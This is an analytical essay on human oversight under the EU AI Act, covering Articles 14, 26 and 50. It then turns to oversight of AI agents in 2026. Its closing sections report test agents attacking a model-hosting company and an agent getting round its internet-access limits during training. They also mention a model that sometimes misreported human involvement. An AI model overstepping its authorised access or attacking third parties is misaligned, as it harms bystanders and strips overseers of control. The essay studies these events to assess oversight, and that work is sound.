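Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design every high-risk AI system so that people can "effectively" oversee it while it is in use. A provider must therefore do more than say there is a human in the loop. The Act does not define "effectively", so a provider, a deployer and a judge may each understand the word differently.

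High-risk systems come in two groups. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and identifying people by their faces. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, and AI in the products they cover, such as medical devices, can be high-risk.

Suppose a hotel chain receives 600 applications for 20 reception jobs. It has bought software that reads the CVs and ranks the applicants. A recruiter looks at the top 60 and decides whom to interview. The software company is the provider, the hotel chain is the deployer, and the recruiter is the overseer.

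### What the provider has to make possible

Under the current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, "in particular where such risks persist" after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. A recruiter overseeing hiring software is therefore there mainly for problems that good data and testing have not removed. A provider that knows its software marks down women has to deal with this in the software before relying on recruiters to catch it.

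The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the software, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In the hotel's case, the provider might build in a button that puts a rejected applicant back on the list, and instruct the hotel to have a second recruiter read a sample of the rejected CVs.

Article 14 then lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

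| What overseers must be able to do | What this could mean at the hotel |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | The recruiter knows that the software often misreads foreign diplomas |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that she may trust a high rank too readily |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows that number 61 may be almost as good as number 60 |
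| Disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system | She can invite the applicant ranked 400th |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the software before it sends out rejections |

The point about automation bias is weaker than it looks, because a person can be aware of a bias and still give in to it. An on-screen warning from the provider may not be enough. In the Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment, users warned about discriminatory software still rated it as fair as other users rated the fair version.

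Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the list in Article 14 singles out automation bias when tiredness, poor motivation and many other biases also affect overseers. They call the list a "loose collection of items" because it includes both specific items, such as a stop button, and vague ones, such as understanding a system's limits.

### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of overseers only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. If the law allowed a football stadium to use such a system to look for banned fans, the stadium could not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority had separately verified it.

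This rule need not apply to the police, or to migration, border and asylum authorities, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Yet a false match by these authorities usually does more harm, since the police may hold a wrongly identified man overnight, while a stadium would only turn him away. There is a good argument for an exception in urgent cases, such as when a border post has only one officer on duty or a suspect is about to leave, but the European Commission's text does not limit the exception to them.

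The rest of Article 14 still applies to these authorities. Article 26 also forbids the police from making a decision with adverse legal effects solely because software identified someone from recordings.

Two checkers are much better than one only if they do not make the same mistake. The word "separately" suggests that each must examine the match personally, but both may have seen the software's 98 per cent confidence score. Two radiologists who see the same reassuring score have the same problem. The stadium could show each checker the camera image beside six similar faces from the database, without revealing which one the software chose.

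### What the hotel has to do

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, which cannot control how the hotel organises its work. The hotel's duties as deployer are in Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the hotel must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The hotel also has to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must inform the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. This duty protects applicants better than the recruiter's override does, because it covers all 600 at once. The hotel also has to keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the system on them.

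The requirement to give overseers "support" might have helped the Polish counsellors, who could change a profile but had about five minutes for each person and little backing from their managers. A court could reasonably decide that support includes enough time. But Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, and it sets no minimum time per case. If the hotel gave its recruiter four hours to check all 600 applications, she could have all the training and authority the Act requires and still have only 24 seconds for each.

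Under a special rule for banks, a bank that complies with financial services law on internal governance automatically fulfils the duty to monitor its AI system. It must still assign a competent overseer, but whether anyone notices a rise in wrongful refusals may depend on rules written for other purposes.

In July 2026 the EU relaxed a related duty in Article 4 of the Act, which had required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They now only have to take measures that help staff develop this knowledge. The hotel still has to train its recruiter under Article 26, but the manager who sets her workload may learn much less about what the recruiter can realistically check.

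### How far the Act follows the 2019 Guidelines

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) lists the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems: risk management, data, documentation, record keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Like the 2019 Guidelines, then, the Act treats human oversight as one safeguard among several and does not treat human control as enough. It requires oversight for every high-risk system, but the amount required depends on the risk.

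The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the Act. So the hotel can't avoid the Act's requirements by having the recruiter sign every rejection. By contrast, human involvement can take a decision outside the scope of Article 22 of the GDPR.

The biggest change since 2019 concerns autonomy. The expert group derived oversight from respect for people's freedom to decide about their own lives. In Article 14, "autonomy" refers only to how independently the machine works. Oversight can still benefit human autonomy because it has to protect fundamental rights, but the Act does not imply that an overseer gives the affected person control. In this respect, the Act is closer to the expert group's 2018 draft, which distinguished human autonomy from machine autonomy.

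Article 14 is also clearer than the Guidelines about whom oversight empowers, because all five abilities belong to the overseer. The hotel must tell a rejected applicant that it used the software, and Article 86 may entitle her to an explanation of the part the software played. Neither the notice nor the explanation allows her to make the recruiter reverse the decision.

Article 14 protects the man whose video app keeps him up until one in the morning even less, because an ordinary video recommender is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Act separately bans manipulative AI that causes significant harm, but he might struggle to show that lost sleep counts as significant harm.

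Koulu fears that a legal duty of oversight would leave little room to ask whether oversight does any good. The word "effectively" partly addresses this fear, because a lawyer for a rejected applicant can argue that a review that almost never catches a mistake is not effective and so does not comply with the law. Whether this argument succeeds will depend on how much evidence courts and authorities demand.

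### Later dates and missing standards

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law of 8 July, postponed them:

| High-risk systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If the provider of the hotel's software releases it in November 2027 and never significantly changes its design, the hotel may be able to use it for ten years without following Articles 14 and 26. The rule spares companies the cost of rebuilding old products, but it also gives them a reason not to improve them. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030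 whether or not their design changes, so a scheme like the Polish profiles could not stay exempt after that date.

Self-driving cars are a further exception. The Act leaves vehicles mainly to the EU's vehicle laws, which are supposed to include similar requirements eventually. Until they do, Article 14 will offer little help to someone in the position of Uber's safety driver.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The Act sets out what a provider must achieve, and standards are meant to explain how. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, to draft them for several areas, including human oversight, according to its *General FAQ*. Following a standard is voluntary, but if a company follows one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, the authorities presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law.

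The planned European standard on transparency and human oversight was still at an early stage in 2026. ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, lists it as a new project in March. A companion standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was further along and went to CEN's members as a draft in May.

The Commission's guidance is also incomplete. After missing a February deadline, the Commission released draft guidelines on high-risk systems on 19 May (Duball, 2026, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*). But the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain only which systems are high-risk, and leave the requirements to later guidelines. The Omnibus now expressly requires the Commission's guidelines to cover Articles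 14 and 26. In the meantime, AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, offers its own guide to Article 14.

Better standards would make the law easier to follow, but they raise the question of who should write them. Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, credit the Act with defining human control in much more detail than earlier EU law, which required it without explaining what it involved. They also contrast laws, which parliaments pass democratically and anyone can read for free, with technical standards, which interested parties agree on in private bodies that usually charge for copies. In 2024, however, the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have access to certain toy safety standards.

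The same court reserves essential political choices for the legislature, and many legal scholars think these include choices about fundamental rights. Such choices can be hard to separate from technical ones. Engineers can decide how large a stop button should be. But if a standard allowed recruiters to read only one rejected CV in a hundred, its drafters would also be deciding how many unfair rejections applicants must tolerate.

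### When a human check replaces a label

Article 14 adds human oversight to other safeguards, whereas Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, allows human review to replace a labelling requirement. Article 50 requires organisations to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or public health. They need no label if somebody has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for publishing it.

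Suppose a town council uses AI to summarize its new flood rules. The council doesn't have to label the summary as AI-written if a press officer who knows the rules checks it against them and the council takes legal responsibility for it. It must still label the summary if the officer only corrects the spelling. The European Commission's Q&A page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by somebody with relevant knowledge and professional judgment, and excludes superficial checks.

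If the press officer misses an error about which streets will flood, readers get a wrong summary and no warning. They also cannot tell whether a text has no label because somebody checked it, because a person wrote it, or because the council broke the rule. Human review here comes close to what critics of the Guidelines feared, which was that one person's attention would replace another protection.

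There is still a reasonable case for the exception. A label does not correct an error or give readers an easy way to find it. If nearly every public notice carried the same label, people might stop noticing it, as doctors do with trivial drug warnings. For readers who need accurate information, a careful check is more useful than a label. But some readers also want to know whether a machine wrote the text, and checking does not tell them that. The council could easily both check the text and label it.

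Article 50 is in one way stricter about human review than Article 14, because the council can avoid the label only if a review has actually taken place. Article 14 requires the provider to make oversight possible, so a hotel recruiter may have every tool she needs and still not open a single CV. The European Commission (2026) covers the exception to the labelling rule in its guidelines of 20 July. The guidelines are not legally binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out, but they show that the Commission can say what counts as a real check when it needs to. Its future guidelines on Article 14 could also say this.

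### Is the recruiter an effective overseer?

The four conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an effective overseer could fill the gap in Article 14. The recruiter must be able to change the result, know enough to do so wisely, carry out what she decides, and want to reduce the risk. Each condition raises a different problem at the hotel.

**Causal power.** The recruiter can reject any of the top 60 applicants or change their order, but if the software hides the other 540, she can't help a good candidate ranked 300th. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference. An override button would be a pseudo-option if the hotel's booking system offered interviews to the original top 20 regardless of what she entered. She needs to be able to find any applicant and add them to the interview list.

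**Epistemic access.** One applicant spent three years caring for his father, and the software recorded those years as unemployment. The explanation "low rank because of gaps in employment" does not reveal the mistake, so the recruiter has to see the CV itself. Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14 mentions understanding a system's output but not its input, which can matter just as much.

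She would also judge better if she read some CVs before seeing their ranks. Seeing the rank first anchors people, so they notice whatever fits it. Research suggests that people are less influenced by the software if they have to think about a case first, though they also like the software less. Reading CVs this way takes time, so the hotel might use a second program to pick out the applications most likely to have been ranked unfairly, but somebody would have to check that program too.

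**Self-control.** By her two hundredth CV, the recruiter may no longer be able to concentrate. After months without a complaint, she may also stop checking because skipping checks seems harmless, which psychologists call learned carelessness. Varied tasks and feedback on her decisions would help, but in hiring she will probably never find out that an applicant she rejected would have been an excellent receptionist. Badly designed oversight can also have the opposite effect, leading people to override the software just to feel needed.

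**Fitting intentions.** Her manager judges her by how well the new receptionists perform. To correct an unfair ranking, she may have to interview people who look weaker on paper. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict, because the same person has to look for unfairness and find the best candidates. The hotel could give the fairness check to someone who does not have to fill the jobs.

Requiring an overseer to justify a sample of all her decisions could improve her motives, but requiring her to justify only those in which she overrides the software, as the Polish counsellors had to, could make her motives worse.

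The Act covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, and Sterz and colleagues find self-control reflected in the power to override or stop the system. The Act does little to address intentions, because the law regulates what people do. Fines give the hotel a reason to comply, but they will not change what the recruiter wants unless the hotel also changes how it judges her work.

The four conditions are more useful than the Act's list for finding out what is missing, but less useful for deciding whether the hotel has done enough. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and call an overseer effective if she is effective enough for the context. They deliberately leave open how much that is, so a court would have to decide whether a recruiter who catches six out of ten serious mistakes is effective.

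### Checklists and tests

The EDPS's 2025 report examines common assumptions about human oversight and considers many of them too optimistic. Its cases count against several that a hotel manager might make. He might assume that the recruiter will spot a bad ranking if the software explains it, but a short explanation made the clinicians choosing antidepressants less accurate. Robodebt is a warning against assuming that a person who is formally responsible for a decision will review it, and the Polish case is a warning against assuming that people will use an override because they have one.

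An inspector therefore needs a way to find out whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches, checklists and experiments. With a checklist, the inspector would confirm that the recruiter has had training, that somebody has told her about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. This takes little effort and would catch an employer who has done nothing. But the hotel could pass even if the recruiter approves every ranking without reading it.

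In an experiment, researchers would watch overseers at work and count the wrong results the overseers detect and correct. The hotel could plant mistakes by adding invented applicants whose CVs the software has clearly misread. It would also have to count the correct rankings that the recruiter makes worse.

Such tests take more work than they seem to. Suppose the recruiter catches 14 of 20 planted mistakes, or 70 per cent. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be from about 46 to 88 per cent. If she caught 140 out of 200, the range would narrow to about 63 to 76 per cent, but reviewing 200 invented applicants would add a third to her work. The hotel might also need to repeat the test when the provider updates the software or a new recruiter takes over. A family hotel could not manage this, though a chain with its own research staff could.

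The provider could do part of the work for all its customers by testing whether typical recruiters understand the screen, but it cannot test how recruiters at a particular hotel perform when half the staff are off sick. Langer and colleagues warn that results from one setting may not apply to another.

Unfair rankings are also harder to count than misread CVs, because no ranking can satisfy every definition of fairness. Langer and colleagues worry that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant, because a company can always explain afterwards why its oversight was the best possible. They suggest combining checklists with experiments, for instance by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear answer. That is sensible, as long as a completed checklist is not itself treated as a clear answer.

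Ben Green wants agencies to show that human oversight works before they rely on it, as part of a larger proposal he calls institutional oversight of government algorithms. An agency would also have to justify using an algorithm at all. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

This rule would have required the Polish ministry, before it profiled hundreds of thousands of people, to find out whether counsellors could correct a wrong profile in five minutes. The Act has no comparable test. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not oblige anyone to measure how many mistakes overseers catch.

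An agency can have staff work through old cases with the new software before any of its results take effect, which answers the objection that it cannot show how people will oversee a system they have never used. A better objection is that Green's rule requires evidence for the new method but not for the old one. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose applicants no better on their own than random selection would have. If software would help such people, an agency that spends two years collecting evidence about oversight prolongs a bad procedure. The agency could meet this objection by testing its present procedure on the same cases, so that the public can see whether the old or the new method makes fewer mistakes.

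Green wrote about governments, and the public review he proposes would be excessive for a hotel choosing software. The demand for evidence suits private companies better. A large employer that rejects 50,000 applicants a year could afford a test, and a small one could rely on results from similar businesses that use the same system.

### The case for flexible wording

The Act's vagueness about effective oversight may be better than a precise rule. Sterz and colleagues regard some vagueness in the idea as essential, because different systems need different kinds of control. A factory robot needs a stop button, whereas for software that recommends students to a university, it may be enough that the admissions committee can ignore a recommendation and report problems to the provider.

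The words "as appropriate and proportionate" allow a hospital to do what is best for its patients. A fixed minimum of five minutes per case would limit a radiologist who now reads 50 mammograms an hour to 12, and it would have helped the Polish counsellors very little, since they already had about that long. If the Act required two people to check every high-risk result, as it does for some face matches, breast screening programmes would have to bring back second readings that find hardly any cancer.

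The Act also lets a provider drop an oversight method that fails, which is useful because research changes faster than legislation. A few years ago, lawmakers might have required systems to explain every recommendation to the overseer, but some explanations have since been found to make people trust bad advice.

The drawback is that providers do not know what they have to build, small firms may avoid useful software because they cannot afford legal advice, and courts in different countries may reach different conclusions. Sterz and colleagues add that following a recognised standard creates only a presumption of compliance. A judge can still find that the oversight was ineffective, so standards written without a clear idea of what "effective" means may not hold up in court.

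These arguments support flexibility about methods more than flexibility about results. The Commission's guidelines could let a hospital assign one person to check a system's output and a hotel assign three, and still expect both to know how well those people catch errors and leave correct results alone. An inspector could then ask either organization how many of the system's mistakes its staff caught last year, how many correct results they overturned, and how it found out.

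## AI agents in 2026: more actions than people can review

The recruiter at the hotel chain sees a ranking of the applicants before any of them hears from the hotel. If the hotel replaced its ranking software with an AI agent, the agent could reject people before she opened any files. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, defines an agent in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) as an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running code or messaging other agents.

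Suppose the agent takes eight actions for each of the 600 applicants. It reads the CV, looks up the diploma, emails a question and so on, until it books an interview or sends a rejection. That makes 4,800 actions. If the recruiter spent five seconds approving each one, she would need almost seven hours, and five seconds is hardly enough to find out what she is approving.

Mistakes are also harder to find in a long chain of actions. If the agent misreads a foreign diploma in its second step, every later step may follow correctly from that mistake, and the recruiter will find nothing wrong with the rejection unless she goes back to the diploma. Speed adds to the problem, because the agent may send 500 emails before she finds the mistake, and unlike a ranking, those cannot be reversed. If the hotel uses one agent to screen applicants and another to write to them, someone who watches only the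 second may not notice that it is working from the first one's mistake.

Software developers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most of the evidence about human review concerns code. Anthropic points out that code is comparatively easy to check, since a developer can run it and see whether it works. Review is probably harder in law, medicine or finance.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

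Developers usually change a program by submitting a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reads before it is added. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) examines what happened next.

The researchers, most of them at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford universities, used the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. The team compared each developer's monthly output before and after they started using AI tools, including only the 564 developers with at least three active months. Its cautious estimate is that AI raised output by about 46 per cent. The company reached its target in the tenth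 month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of changes as AI-written.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that software reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company's total output roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. For every 100 changes in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. If the percentages apply to the same months, people reviewed 89 of the first 100 and about 211 of the 310, so the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

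The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. A silent approval doesn't prove that the reviewer rubber-stamped the change, since good code may need no comment. But it would be surprising if the code had improved so much at the same time as reviewers' workloads grew.

Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes. The missing reviews may never have caught much, like most second readings in breast screening, or the software reviewers may have caught what people would have caught. But He and colleagues warn that these figures miss many defects, and developers won't undo a change because of a security hole that nobody has found. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that appeared after a clear mammogram, but the company had no comparable record. The figures also come from a single firm with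 unlimited AI budgets, so they may not be typical.

Evidence from open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, is less clear. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of 33,596 agent-written changes in popular projects, though they note that somebody may have looked without leaving a trace. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects at 224 organisations and found that about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI were formally reviewed by someone other than their author. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes, but this gap disappears after adjusting for who contributed them. For people who run fleets of agents, the share fell below 30 per cent, but it was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before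 coding agents were in use, so the agents can explain only part of the difference.

### How often people approve and interrupt

A coding agent can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are harmless, so the high approval rate alone is not evidence that users are careless.

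Anthropic therefore ran a kind of test that the Polish labour ministry never tried. It paid 1,053 testers, through a research firm, to work on coding tasks and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose own files were at risk. Still, the decline within a session suggests that people review each request less reliably when they are asked more often.

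Anthropic published these results to justify a commercial decision to let software check most commands by default instead of asking the user. It says the software blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe. But he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that its software stops attackers from hijacking an agent with hidden instructions.

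Users are much more critical of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts, and reject 39 per cent of them. Some of these users probably just changed their minds, and an agent may depart from an approved plan. Even so, a person can carefully read one plan, but not 200 separate commands. The hotel recruiter would likewise do better to settle the rules for rejection with the agent in advance than to approve 4,800 actions.

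Anthropic reported in February that people supervise Claude Code differently as they gain experience. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is the work it does between starting and stopping, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic infers that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

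This is plausible, but a high rate of interruptions does not show that users are catching mistakes. Users interrupted to supply missing information or a correction in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in another 17 per cent. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more help. Anthropic does not report how many mistakes users failed to interrupt.

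Anthropic also examined the use of its models in other firms' products. A person was involved in some way in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. The true figures may be lower, because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic found that the model sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

### What financial regulators doubt

Financial regulators reached a similar view in 2026. On 21 May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board considered retaining overall accountability more important than step-by-step approval. The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its recommendations are not binding.

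The regulators still saw a role for human oversight. In June the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) included it among twelve practices for banks, insurers and other financial firms, and said its form should depend on a system's risk, complexity and autonomy. But the Board also said that agents posed a distinct challenge to human oversight, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

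Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, was more direct in her 30 June speech, *Agents of change* (2026). She doubted that firms could realistically have a person check everything their agents do. She was thinking partly of agents that trade. If forty investment firms each have an agent that sells bonds when bad news arrives, a supervisor at each firm could approve every sale with good reason, but together the sales may cause a crash. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined this danger in November and warned that increasingly autonomous systems could make markets more volatile.

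Breeden raised the possibility of switches that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The idea resembles Bainbridge's advice on very fast failures in chemical plants.

Accountability, which the executives preferred in May, has an advantage over approval because it rests with somebody who can change the system. A director who answers for a trading agent can limit how much it sells in an hour, while a supervisor who approves its sales usually cannot. But the director also has to know what the agent is doing before a crash, because blaming her afterwards may be right but does not protect anyone's savings.

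### Deciding whether to run an agent at all

Monitoring agents instead of approving their actions also works only if somebody notices a problem in time. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

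Human-in-command, the last of the three modes in the 2019 Guidelines, includes the decision whether to use a system at all. A person can make that decision without following thousands of actions. OpenAI exercised this kind of control twice in September. By 25 September it had said that it would pause training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had got round limits on its internet access during training on 20 September. The Associated Press linked it to incidents in the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

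These decisions were much more powerful than any approval button because a pause stops every agent it covers at once, including those with faults that nobody has identified. OpenAI presumably gave up income by withholding a model it had planned to sell, so a company can use this control against its short-term interest.

The people an agent might harm still depend entirely on the company's judgment. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and let its largest planned training run go ahead on 28 August. The agent got round its limits just over three weeks later. OpenAI then said it would resume training once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but it gave nobody outside the company a veto over that decision.

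If somebody's agents attack a hosting company, a small design firm that stores its files there may lose a year's work, although it never bought or used the agents, or agreed to the test. The firm is worse off than the loan applicant, who at least knows which bank to complain to. It would be better protected if the developer could stop its agents at any time but needed an independent body's agreement to restart them after a serious incident. The developer knows its system best and can act within hours, which is a good reason to let it stop the agents without asking anyone. Restarting them is less urgent, and the developer has a financial interest in doing it early.

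### How EU rules reach agents

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. Like other software, an agent is high-risk if its intended purpose is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. From 2 December 2027, an agent that selects job applicants will therefore generally have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including effective human oversight under Article 14. A coding agent usually will not have to meet these requirements, even if it can delete a company's customer database.

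Many agents are general assistants that can do almost any office task. If the hotel uses an agent to reject job applicants, and the developer did not intend it for hiring, the hotel can become its provider under Article 25 of the Act. The hotel would then have to ensure that people can effectively oversee an agent it did not build, which may be a good reason not to use one this way.

The Act also regulates the general-purpose models on which agents run, however they are used. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025, but they have until August 2027 to bring models released before then into compliance. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce serious risks to the public, protect the models against theft and misuse, and report serious incidents.

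Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, test models itself and require developers to reduce risks. If necessary, it can require them to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

Because of these powers, the developer is no longer the only one who can decide that a model is too dangerous to offer. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model or resume training, so the Commission will often learn of a problem after the developer does. Another limit is that the duties concern models that a company places on the EU market. Agents can do damage during an internal test, as they did in July, and it is less clear what the Commission could do about a model that is not yet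 on the market.

The design firm that lost its files could complain to a national authority, but it could not make the Commission withdraw the model. If the Commission fined the developer, the firm would receive none of the money and would have to sue for compensation under national law.
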